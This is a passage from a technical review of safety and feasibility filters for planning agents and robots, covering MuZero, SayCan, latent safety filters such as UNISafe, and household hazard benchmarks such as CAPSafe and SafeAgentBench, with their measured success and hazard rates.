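| 7 | Reward | −0.84 ± 0.11 | 0.21 ± 0.62 | – |

With three blocks, the unfiltered planner never found a rewarding state or finished the task, while the filtered one finished in five steps on average. The benefit shrank quickly with more blocks. With seven, the planners' search scores were too close to tell apart, although the filtered planner still earned more reward when it acted. The difference in reward was about three times its standard error with both five and seven blocks, which is fairly good evidence for an experiment with only four runs.

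The filter may not account for all of the improvement. Its prompt included rules the researchers wrote by hand, such as that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it. The unfiltered model's prompt, as they describe it, contained only the state, the action and four examples. Giving both systems the same rules would show how much of the improvement came from removing actions and how much from the extra information.

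In a separate test with three blocks, the researchers used the simulator itself as the world model, so every prediction was correct, and varied the accuracy of the filter. The planner did well with an accurate filter but failed badly with an inaccurate one, especially when it could run only a few simulations. The researchers call these failures "catastrophic", by which they mean that the robot didn't stack the blocks, not that it caused damage. An inaccurate filter can remove the only action that leads to the goal, and the planner then never considers a plan that would work, even if its world model is perfect.

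### A small chance for excluded actions

Khetarpal's team proved that a planner can guard against this without giving up much. Suppose the filter keeps k of n actions and only one sequence of L actions solves the task. A planner that tries sequences at random needs nᴸ attempts on average without the filter and kᴸ with it. If the filter keeps 4 of 20 actions and the sequence is 5 actions long, the average falls from 3.2 million attempts to 1,024. But if the filter removes any action in that sequence, the planner will never succeed.

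The solution is to give the excluded actions a small total probability, ε. At each step, the k permitted actions then have a probability of (1 − ε)/k each, and the others have a probability of ε/(n − k) each. The best ε depends on how many necessary actions the filter has removed, but the planner doesn't have this number. It therefore picks ε at random before each attempt from 2L + 3 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. By the theorem, the average number of attempts is then at most e(2L + 3) times what it would be with the best ε for each task, where e is about 2.72.

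In the example, that factor is about 35, but the planner needs fewer attempts than this implies. If the filter has kept all five necessary actions, the planner needs about 5,300 attempts on average. If it has removed one, the planner needs about 135,000, which is still far fewer than 3.2 million.

The theorem assumes that the planner can recognize a success. Letting excluded actions back in protects the planner from a bad filter, but if it judges its attempts using a faulty world model, some of those actions may appear to succeed when they would actually fail. For example, a robot's filter may correctly rule out taking a bowl from a locked cabinet. The robot would still occasionally imagine doing so, and might choose that plan because its model wrongly predicts that it works.

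### Why MuZero can search through illegal moves

MuZero learned to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without a simulator of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) compares it with its predecessor AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator and removed illegal moves from every position in its search. MuZero removed them only from the real position where the search started, for which the game could supply a list of legal moves. Deeper in the search, it could consider illegal moves and even continue past the end of the game. MuZero still matched AlphaZero's superhuman performance in all three games.

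Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The way MuZero searches makes this effective. At each imagined position s, it explores the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q is the average result of the move in the search so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the probability that the network gives to the move. N(s) and N(s, a) count how often the search has tried any move from the position and this move in particular, and c is about 1.3. After 800 tries, an untried move with P = 0.3 gets a bonus of about 11, so the search would have tried it long before. One with P = 0.0001 gets a bonus of less than 0.004, so the search will hardly ever try it. The network's predictions thus act as a rough filter, though they suppress bad legal moves in much the same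 way as illegal ones.

Some illegal moves still enter MuZero's search. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) shows a search tree for Gomoku, a game where players try to get five stones in a row. The tree includes positions where a player has put a stone on an occupied point, and others after the end of the game. The share of positions beyond the end grows as the game nears its finish and as the search gets larger, because fewer valid moves are left to explore. These positions did little harm, because the network still predicted the winner with high confidence. Schrittwieser and colleagues had trained it to do this by treating the end of a game as a state that the game never leaves.

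MuZero has two advantages that a household robot lacks. It trains on games that it plays using its own search, so if it overrates a line of play, it will probably try it, lose, and learn from the loss. Sommer and Schilling corrected their robot's imagined grasps in a similar way, but a robot in a real home can't safely make every mistake it would need to learn from. MuZero also gets a list of legal moves before it acts, and no such list exists for a robot in a home.

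Like the backward model, MuZero shows that an agent can imagine impossible states without coming to harm in the game, as long as those states don't distort its estimates for real ones. Zhao and colleagues list MuZero among the agents their evaluator could help, but didn't test the two together. Any benefit would probably be larger in games where MuZero's model is less accurate. In Atari games, for example, MuZero's performance stopped improving after about 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that model errors may be the reason.

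### Invalid actions in text and game worlds

Agents built on language models make errors much like the one with the locked cabinet. ALFWorld is a text-based game of household chores, played by typing commands such as "open fridge 1". *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes an ALFWorld agent that had to put some soap in a cabinet. It found the soap, closed the cabinet, tried to put the soap inside, and never recovered.

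Their remedy was a second language model with two jobs. Before the task, it writes advice on how to go about it, such as where to look for an egg. During the task, it summarizes the current situation, and the system looks up what experts did next in similar situations. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

γ · p(agent) + (1 − γ) · p(experts),

where p(agent) is the probability that the agent's own model gives to the action, p(experts) is the action's share of the experts' choices, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Nothing here checks a precondition. The system favors actions that its records cover, and experts seldom try to put things into closed cabinets.

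Qiao and colleagues measured the share of games in which an agent tried at least one invalid action. They compared their system with NAT and ETO, which learn from failed attempts in different ways, and with KnowAgent, which uses manually written knowledge about actions.

| System | Invalid actions, familiar tasks | Invalid actions, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | 45.7% | 50.0% |
| ETO | 34.3% | 36.6% |
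| KnowAgent | 33.6% | 44.8% |
| World knowledge model | 32.9% | 29.9% |

On familiar tasks, the best two systems differed by one game out of 140. On unfamiliar tasks, the new system was clearly better, but it still tried something invalid in three games out of ten. Removing the records of what experts did, which were meant to prevent invalid actions, lowered its success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 76.9% to 75.4%, so most of its advantage there came from the advice on how to do the job. These agents used language models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

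*WALL-E* (2024) describes a system that learns explicit rules instead. After the agent acts, the system compares the outcome with a language model's prediction, and the language model proposes rules that would have corrected any errors. In Minecraft, for instance, a rule might be that mining iron requires at least a stone pickaxe. The system revises the rules as more evidence comes in and drops unnecessary ones. The agent plans with model predictive control, using the language model and the rules together as its world model.

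In Minecraft, this system's success rate was 15 to 30% higher than earlier agents', and it needed 8 to 20 fewer rounds of replanning. An agent replans when a plan fails, so this system probably made fewer impossible plans, although plans can also fail for other reasons. Unlike the evaluator in the lava game, it learns from real attempts that its model was wrong about. These give it direct evidence about the errors that matter for planning, but it has to make the attempts first.

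### Winning the game and staying out of the lava

These studies measured success, reward, speed, invalid actions, and how often agents chose impossible targets, but none measured harm. The lava game comes closest, because lava is a hazard and the agent can't undo stepping into it. But Zhao and colleagues report only how many games the agents won, and an agent can fail to win without dying, for example by wandering in search of a state that doesn't exist.

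A filter could therefore improve the success rate and make the agent die more often. Suppose an agent wins 50% of its games, dies in lava in 20%, and runs out of time in 30%. With a filter, it wastes less time on impossible waypoints and crosses more of the grid. It might then win 60% of its games, die in 25%, and run out of time in 15%. A filter could just as plausibly reduce deaths, since an agent that is wrong about where it can go may well walk into lava. The researchers could find out which happens by counting deaths separately from timeouts, which is easy in a simulated game.

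The household game is an even weaker measure of harm. When an agent tries something invalid, nothing happens and the agent only loses a turn. The game also doesn't penalize dangerous actions that work. One of Qiao and colleagues' example chores is to put a clean egg in the microwave. An agent that does so gets full marks, even though an egg heated in its shell can explode.

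## Robots that avoid futures their model cannot predict

A robot that makes a mistake can spill, break or hit something, whereas an agent that steps into lava in a game does no damage. Robotics researchers have tried several ways to prevent such mistakes. An early system, SayCan, favored actions that the robot could probably carry out. More recent systems reject actions that a world model predicts will lead to failure, and some also reject actions whose results the model can't predict reliably.

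### Favoring actions that will probably work

A language model can explain how to clean up a spilled drink, but it may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that doesn't have one. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues dealt with this by making the language model choose from a list of skills that the robot had learned, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple". For each skill, their system, SayCan, multiplies two probabilities:

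p(the skill is a useful next step) × p(the robot would succeed if it tried the skill now).

The robot multiplies the language model's probability for each skill by that skill's chance of success. It carries out the skill with the highest product, then repeats the process. Suppose the language model gives 0.6 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge". If no sponge is in view, picking one up might have a 5% chance of success and finding one a 90% chance. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

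Ahn and colleagues estimated the chance of picking something up with a network trained on a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, which makes the expected reward equal to the probability of success. For putting things down, they set the probability to 1 and relied on the language model to suggest this skill only when the robot was holding something. SayCan has no world model and evaluates each skill only in the current state, so it can't predict whether a later step will be possible.

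Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions, and human raters judged whether it chose the right skills and whether it completed the task. In a real office kitchen, it chose correctly for 81% of the instructions and completed 60%. In a mock kitchen where it had learned its skills, it chose correctly for 84% and completed 74%. Without the success probabilities, the system chose correctly for 67%, compared with SayCan's 84% in the mock kitchen. That comparison covers only the choice of skills, so it doesn't show how many more tasks the probabilities helped the robot complete.

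The weighting helped most on the eleven instructions where feasibility mattered most. These started from different stages of a task, so the right next step depended on what the robot had already done. SayCan chose correctly for seven of them, compared with two without the weighting. The weighting made no difference for fifteen instructions that spelled out what to do. It also introduced mistakes, since wrong success probabilities caused 35% of SayCan's errors.

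These results concern competence, not harm. Raters did mark collisions as unsafe, but only in recordings collected for training, so that Ahn and colleagues could exclude the unsafe ones.

SayCan is now mainly of historical interest. It couldn't easily respond when a skill failed despite a high predicted chance of success, and a follow-up, Inner Monologue, added feedback from the environment. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) cites π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, both from 2025, as examples of how capable robots have become since. These are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They don't need a fixed list of skills, so a system like SayCan may have nothing to score. A filter for such a robot has to judge the movements themselves.

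### How a latent safety filter works

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter, which checks each action before the robot takes it and overrides any action that it predicts would make a failure unavoidable. The filter works with the world model's latent state, z, a list of numbers that summarizes what the cameras and other sensors show.

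The filter first needs a way to detect failures. People label images from recorded runs as safe or failed, for example by whether there is candy on the table. A classifier learns from these labels to turn a latent state z into a number ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The researchers therefore don't have to write an equation for a spill.

The classifier recognizes a spill only once it has happened, which is too late. The filter therefore also learns a value function, V(z), which measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best from now on:

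V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}.

Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after an action, and the maximum is over the actions the robot could take. The minimum means that the worst moment of a future determines its value. Suppose a robot has half lifted an open bag of candy and ℓ(z) is 0.8. If it keeps pulling, the candy will fall out, so the next state has a value of −0.6. If it lowers the bag, the next state has a value of 0.4. The current value is 0.4, because the robot can still lower the bag. If it had pulled so hard that lowering the bag also led to −0.6, the current value would be −0.6, even though all the candy was still inside. Using the minimum prevents a long calm period from making up for a spill, as it could in an ordinary sum of rewards.

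There are too many latent states to calculate V exactly, so the researchers approximate it with reinforcement learning inside the world model. This also produces a safety policy that chooses the most cautious action. When the robot is running, the filter uses the world model to predict the state that a proposed action would lead to. If V is above a small threshold in that state, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it takes the safety policy's action. The filter ran 15 times a second on the real robot. Unlike a predictive safety filter, which keeps a backup plan through recursive feasibility, this filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

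In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In a recorded failure, the value function detected the problem at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect it until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter cut failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%. Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter that estimated the risk of failure instead. It reduced failures to 22%, but only with a threshold so strict that 70% of the runs ended with the task unfinished.

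### Keeping the Skittles in the bag

Nakamura and colleagues then had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of people using the arm to lift the bag without spilling, and 150 of spills.

To test the filter on a controller that would make mistakes, the researchers trained one to imitate 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. When the bag was open, this controller spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A controller trained on good demonstrations dropped one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter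 did not hinder it.

The filter doesn't depend on where the proposed actions come from. When a person controlling the arm tried to jerk the bag upward, the filter stopped the movement, but it only slowed side-to-side movements. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a similar filter for obstacle avoidance on a real humanoid robot.

A feasibility filter would not have prevented these spills, because the robot can easily lift an open bag by its closed end and every precondition for doing so holds. The latent filter prevented most of them because it had learned what a spill looks like and which movements lead to one.

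The filter was much less reliable with unfamiliar candy. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement known to cause a spill and changed the bag or the background. The filter prevented spills with Skittles in green and purple bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer. With one kind, it started to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. They suggest that the filter recognized the similar-looking bags but its world model could not predict how the stiffer ones would move.

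Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulation, the researchers trained a world model on recordings of a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to avoid a collision, because the model had never learned that the car could do so.

### The car that teleports out of danger

A world model can also imagine an escape that doesn't exist. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of two areas, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the model imagines the car driving into that area, the car jumps to somewhere safe in the next image.

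A safety filter can exploit such an error much as a planner does. Its value function rates a state by the outcome of the best action, so a single imagined teleport can make a car that can no longer avoid a crash look safe. The filter then does not intervene.

The state after the teleport looks normal, so checking only the predicted state may miss the error. In one test with the car, a filter that checked whether the predicted states were familiar recognized only 56% of the unsafe states, while Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, recognized 95%. UNISafe instead checks whether the model has enough experience to predict what a particular action does in a particular state.

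UNISafe measures the model's ignorance with an ensemble, a group of five or ten small networks that learn to predict the next latent state from the same data but start with different random settings. Where there are plenty of data, the networks should learn to make similar predictions. Where data are scarce, they tend to disagree. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, so the measure has to separate disagreement from ordinary randomness. UNISafe calculates

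u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts that a coin will land heads half the time, the two terms are equal and u is 0. The networks know how the coin behaves, even though they can't predict the toss.

Suppose two networks predict where a cup will end up, each with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter. With the version of H that UNISafe uses, u is about 0.12 if the predictions are centered 1 centimeter apart and 0.68 if they are 4 centimeters apart. If each network's standard deviation were 4 centimeters, u would be less than 0.01 for a gap of 1 centimeter.

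### Choosing the threshold

UNISafe treats an imagined step as a failure if u is above a threshold, ε. Seo and colleagues set ε using recordings that they kept out of training, of which the simulated block task described below had 100. For each recording, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stayed below. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as ε.

This method, conformal prediction, guarantees that if a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps will fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms about familiar situations, but it doesn't limit how many dangerous errors the filter misses. The filter can miss many if the threshold is too high. In the test with the car, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognized from 95% to 43%.

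The filter then replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier recognizes a failure or if the ensemble disagrees too much. The value function works as before, so the robot stays away from states where its only remaining options are to fail or to do something the model can't predict.

### Pulling a block from a stack

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran a controller from 1,000 random starting positions with different filters, and later repeated the test with a second controller trained to imitate safe demonstrations. A run counts as unfinished if time ran out before the robot succeeded or failed.

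| Controller | Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reward | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Trained by imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| | Plain latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| | Trained only on successes | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

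With the first controller, UNISafe's failure rate was 10 percentage points lower than the plain filter's, but its success rate was only 4 points higher, because most of the failures it prevented became unfinished runs. It also overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the plain filter. Another version of UNISafe used a simpler measure that didn't separate ignorance from randomness. It had slightly fewer failures, 18%, but left 28% of the runs unfinished.

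The version trained only on successes comes closest to a pure coverage filter. It had no examples of failure, so it could avoid failures only by avoiding unfamiliar situations. It did about as well as the plain filter with the first controller, and UNISafe, which avoids both known failures and unfamiliar situations, did better than either. The comparison is imperfect because the success-only version learned from 1,500 recordings instead of 3,000, but it suggests that examples of failure add useful information beyond coverage.

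With the second controller, the plain filter increased failures from 44% to 51%. Seo and colleagues observed that it sometimes intervened late and then proposed abrupt, unsafe actions. A safety filter with a wrong model can therefore be more dangerous than no filter.

Seo and colleagues also tested applying the restriction during training, where it affects the imagined experience instead of the choice of action. They trained a policy in imagination and subtracted a penalty from its reward whenever the ensemble disagreed. At least in this test, the penalty did not remove the need for a filter when the policy acted. The policy failed in 63% of the runs without UNISafe and 26% with it, although 33% of the runs with UNISafe were unfinished.

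How much UNISafe helps depends on the data. When Seo and colleagues used only 1,000 recordings of the car carefully avoiding danger, the plain filter was no better than chance at telling safe states from unsafe ones, while UNISafe reached a balanced accuracy of 84%. When they added 500 recordings of random driving, including some in which the car entered the danger zone, both filters reached 97%.

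### Playing Jenga

Seo and colleagues tested a filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player pulls a block from a tower and places it on top. The training data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 recordings of random movements that didn't touch the tower. The researchers then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and let the filter override the actions.

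The tower fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe. The researchers had given the plain filter a stricter threshold for intervening because it tended to overrate the safety of unfamiliar actions. UNISafe overrode 19% of actions, compared with 8% for the plain filter.

Every replay started from a sequence that had ended in failure, so this test measures how often a filter can prevent a failure but not how often it would disrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. A robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. In a separate demonstration, though, a person controlling the arm could still tilt and pull blocks with UNISafe switched on.

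Even the safety policy's action may have an unpredictable result. Seo and colleagues added a rule that the robot should then stop and wait for a person. The robot kept working when they changed the color of the target block but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. Stopping works well for Jenga because an untouched tower stays up.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as impossible

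UNISafe rejects known failures and futures that its data cover poorly. It doesn't check whether an action's preconditions are met, so its results support the safety claim only if "feasible" means "well covered by the model's data".

If the kitchen robot's latent state doesn't represent the lock on the familiar cabinet, every network in the ensemble may confidently predict that the robot will end up holding a bowl, and UNISafe will then allow an impossible action. The networks may also disagree about a new kind of cabinet that the robot could easily open, in which case UNISafe will block a feasible action.

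A coverage filter has one safety advantage over a feasibility filter. People usually record robots doing harmless things, so many harmful actions are also unfamiliar. If nobody has microwaved a metal spoon in the recordings, the ensemble's predictions may disagree, and UNISafe may reject the plan even though every precondition holds. But unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to harm, as the success-only filter's 28% failure rate shows, and it becomes less reliable as the robot gains experience. If the data come to include many microwaved spoons that didn't spark, a model may confidently predict that no spoon will.

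Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong or biased even when the training data cover the situation, and that the filter will then be wrong as well.

### When every network is wrong

Cao and Bansal demonstrate this with another simulated car. They trained a world model on 1,500 ordinary drives, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Every network in UNISafe's ensemble had learned the normal speed, so they all made similar wrong predictions there. Disagreement between the networks was no higher inside the slippery area than outside it, and the car crashed into an obstacle.

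Cao and Bansal's filter compares the model's predictions with what actually happens. At each step, it measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the state that the next camera image implies. It then assumes that the next prediction may be off by up to a distance q, and uses the lowest safety value within that distance:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q,

where ẑ is the predicted state. If recent predictions have been accurate, q is small and the filter behaves much like the plain one. When the car entered the slippery area, the errors grew, q increased and the safety value fell, so the filter steered away in time.

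The filter is designed to keep q at a level that the error exceeds on a chosen share of steps, which was 20% in the experiments with robot arms. It sets q at a percentile of past errors. The percentile rises by 4 points whenever an error exceeds q and falls by 1 point otherwise, so it stays steady on average when one error in five exceeds q. An upper limit on q, based on earlier recordings, excludes wildly implausible states.

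Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error can exceed q, but the limit is weak for short tasks. With the settings they used on a real robot, a ten-second run would involve 150 decisions. For a run of that length, there is at least a 75% probability under the theorem that the error exceeds q on no more than about 56% of the steps. The theorem also assumes that the run resembles the recordings used for calibration, which may not be true once the filter starts overriding actions. The limit applies only to how often predictions are badly wrong, so it does not cap how often the robot does harm.

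In a hardware test by Cao and Bansal, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can, and a run failed if the tomato landed elsewhere. They replayed 60 successful and 60 failed attempts with each of four filters, 480 runs in all. One third of the attempts were ordinary, one third included a sudden jerk of the dustpan, and in the remaining third the filter received images that were ten steps, or two thirds of a second, out of date.

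In ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed attempts. When the robot jerked the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many, while the plain filter and another adaptive filter largely failed. With old images, the new filter made twice as many rescues as the next best filter. Cao and Bansal suggest that the old images still looked like UNISafe's training data, so its networks agreed and it responded too weakly.

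In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal made the world model less accurate by changing its time steps or delaying its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures. However, it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled, so the new filter completed the task more often.

The filter also becomes cautious only after it has observed a prediction error. This was soon enough for the slippery car, because the small errors came before it reached the obstacle. But the filter would react too late if a robot's first wrong prediction was that a glass would survive a fall.

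### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A filter can prevent every failure by refusing every action, so its failure rate means little unless researchers also measure how much it hinders the robot. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares filters adjusted to miss the same share of hazardous actions, about 2%. In the simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. When a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

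The planner is the same in each case, but the filters read different latent states. One uses the state that the planner's world model had already learned. Another uses the state of a world model that also learned to predict safety. A third has its own encoder, a network that turns camera images into a latent state and was trained only to tell safe actions from hazardous ones.

| Latent state | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
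|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 72% | 48% |
| From the planner's model | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| From joint training | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| From a separate encoder | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The separate encoder did so much better largely because it represented the block. Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter with the separate encoder made the right decision for both scenes in 86% of the pairs, the jointly trained filter in 10%, and the filter that used the planner's own latent state in none. The block was visible in the camera images, but the planner's model had learned to predict the next latent state without representing it. A precondition check that read this latent state couldn't be used to determine whether the path was clear either.

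A filter can have an overall miss rate of 2% and still miss many hazards of one kind. The filter based on the planner's model met the 2% target by catching nearly all the hazards that involved walls, but it missed 15% of those that involved the block. The filter with the separate encoder missed 3% of the block hazards.

Mootz and colleagues also propose a way to measure how cautious a filter must be when it relies on latent states. They sort recorded actions into groups in which both the latent states and the actions are similar. If a group contains 99 safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes a single decision for each group must refuse all 100 to avoid the hazard. The researchers define overlap as the share of all safe actions that are in a group with at least one hazard. They prove that such a filter must refuse at least that share of safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded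 hazard.

The overlap was 96% to 97% for the planner's latent state, 94% to 96% for the jointly trained one, and 44% to 46% for the separate encoder. These figures don't predict how often a real filter will refuse, because a real filter can make different decisions within a group, and smaller groups give lower figures. The measure still identified the best of the three latent states before anyone ran the planner, but it has been tested only once, with one world model in one simulated maze.

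The filter with the separate encoder also allowed the most collisions of the three. This may be because the other two often stopped the ball early, and a ball that keeps moving has more chances to hit something. They left it stranded in 61% and 68% of the runs in which it could have reached the goal, compared with 22% for the separate encoder. The 2% miss rate also may not carry over to these runs, because Mootz and colleagues set it using recordings of random actions, not actions a planner had proposed.

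## Plans that can be carried out and still do harm

Unlike the household game ALFWorld, newer household simulations count the hazards an agent causes while carrying out a plan, so researchers can measure how often a plan that works is also safe. At least when language models plan chores, the plans that work are not safe very often.

### A kitchen with a dozen hazards

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato or making coffee with milk. Each simulated home has about 96 objects, and a task takes about 22 steps on average. The simulator enforces preconditions, and a separate program checks whether each action causes a hazard. At the end of the task, it also checks for hazards left behind, such as a burner that is still on.

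The hazards come from a list of 41 causes, each combining an action with properties of the objects involved. Turning on a microwave is a hazard if there is metal inside, even a metal spoon in a bowl. An average scene has 12 potential hazards, about five during the task and seven after it. In one scene, the agent has to microwave a slice of potato on a plate. The microwave already contains a metal spoon and a dirty plate with a metal knife on it, another plate is made of metal, and one of the potatoes has gone bad.

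Every task has at least one safe plan, so the agent never has to choose between safety and finishing the job. For example, it can take the spoon out or pick a different plate. It also gets a complete written description of the home, so it doesn't have to spot anything in an image.

### Finishing the job and finishing it safely

Farag and colleagues tested nine models. The first three columns of figures are for a basic prompt that doesn't mention safety. The last column is each model's best result with various safety prompts.

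| Model | Task completed | No hazard | Completed with no hazard | Best with safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 37% | 36% | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 30% | 25% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 31% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 25% | 16% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60% | 27% | 16% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% | 28% | 16% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 32% | 12% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 37% | 12% | 20% |
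| Mistral-7B | 21% | 35% | 11% | 16% |

With the basic prompt, Gemini 3 Pro completed nearly every task, but it caused a hazard in more than 60% of the tasks it completed. Gemini also had the highest safe success rate, 78.19%, when it was given examples of safe plans and safety guidelines and revised its own plan. Even then, about 13% of its completed tasks involved a hazard.

The standard is strict, since a run counts as unsafe if a single cabinet is left open. But on average, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still triggered roughly 15% of the high-severity hazards, which include running a microwave with a sponge inside.

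The strongest of these models date from late 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The models may also rank differently on other tests. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed (agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Qwen3-4B avoided hazards exactly as often as Gemini, although it completed only a third as many tasks. Farag and colleagues warn that a weak planner can look safe because it handles harmless objects unrelated to the task.

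But failed tasks were not generally safer. Their figures for the basic prompt imply that the nine models together caused a hazard in just under 69% of both the tasks they completed and the tasks they failed. Under the earlier harm accounting, this suggests that turning failures into successes would leave the rate of harm about the same. This is only a rough test, because some of the failed plans may have been feasible but missed the goal.

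### Recognizing a hazard and planning around it

Farag and colleagues also showed the models 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe, and asked whether each was safe. Qwen3-32B did best overall, judging 92.6% of the actions correctly and identifying 91.8% of the unsafe ones. Yet only 28% of its plans were free of hazards with the basic prompt, and 51% at best.

Part of this gap arises because the chance of missing at least one hazard grows with the number of hazards. A model with a 91.8% chance of catching each of twelve hazards, independently of the others, has only a 36% chance of catching them all. A plan may not run into all twelve, so the real figure could be higher.

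Gemini's error rate on single actions doesn't explain how few of its plans were free of hazards. It caught 99.2% of unsafe actions, and at that rate it would catch all twelve hazards in a plan about 91% of the time. With the basic prompt, however, only 37% of its plans were free of hazards. A likely reason is that the single-action test included an instruction to look for hazards, while the basic planning prompt did not. With the full set of safety prompts, 85% of its plans were free of hazards.

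The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a similar gap in results from another benchmark, *AGENTSAFE*, which scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the agents tested perceived hazards but didn't plan around them.

### Wiping the plate too late

Whether some plans are safe depends on the order of their steps. Suppose a robot has to put an apple on a plate, and it opens the cabinet and finds that the plate is dirty. If it puts the apple on the plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks fine, but the apple has touched the dirt. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks for safety before or after the step that creates the risk. It has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, and the agent has to work from images.

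When given a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 42.5% safely. GPT-4o satisfied 81.5% of the conditions that apply after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 16.7% of those that must be met beforehand, such as wiping the plate.

An ordinary precondition check wouldn't stop a robot from putting an apple on a dirty plate, because that is as feasible as putting it on a clean one.

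### When a plan ought to fail

Sometimes the instruction itself is dangerous. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones. One hazardous task was to put eggs in the microwave and turn it on, the kind of chore that ALFWorld rewards. The simulator's controller checked that actions were feasible before carrying them out, for example that an object was within reach.

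Yin and colleagues tested nine agent designs, all using GPT-4, now an old model. Even the most cautious design refused only 10% of the dangerous instructions that spelled out what to do. Agents refused more often when the instruction was abstract, such as "causing harm to property", probably because the wording made the danger obvious.

Some agents did little harm because they planned badly. To separate incompetence from caution, the researchers let θ be the share of safe tasks that an agent completes and α the chance that it notices a danger and avoids it. Leaving out the tasks it refuses, the agent should then complete a share

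θ(1 − α)

of the hazardous ones. If it completes 80% of the safe tasks and 60% of the hazardous ones, α is 25%. This assumes that the two sets of tasks are equally difficult. In all nine designs, poor planning prevented more harm than refusals and deliberate failures combined.

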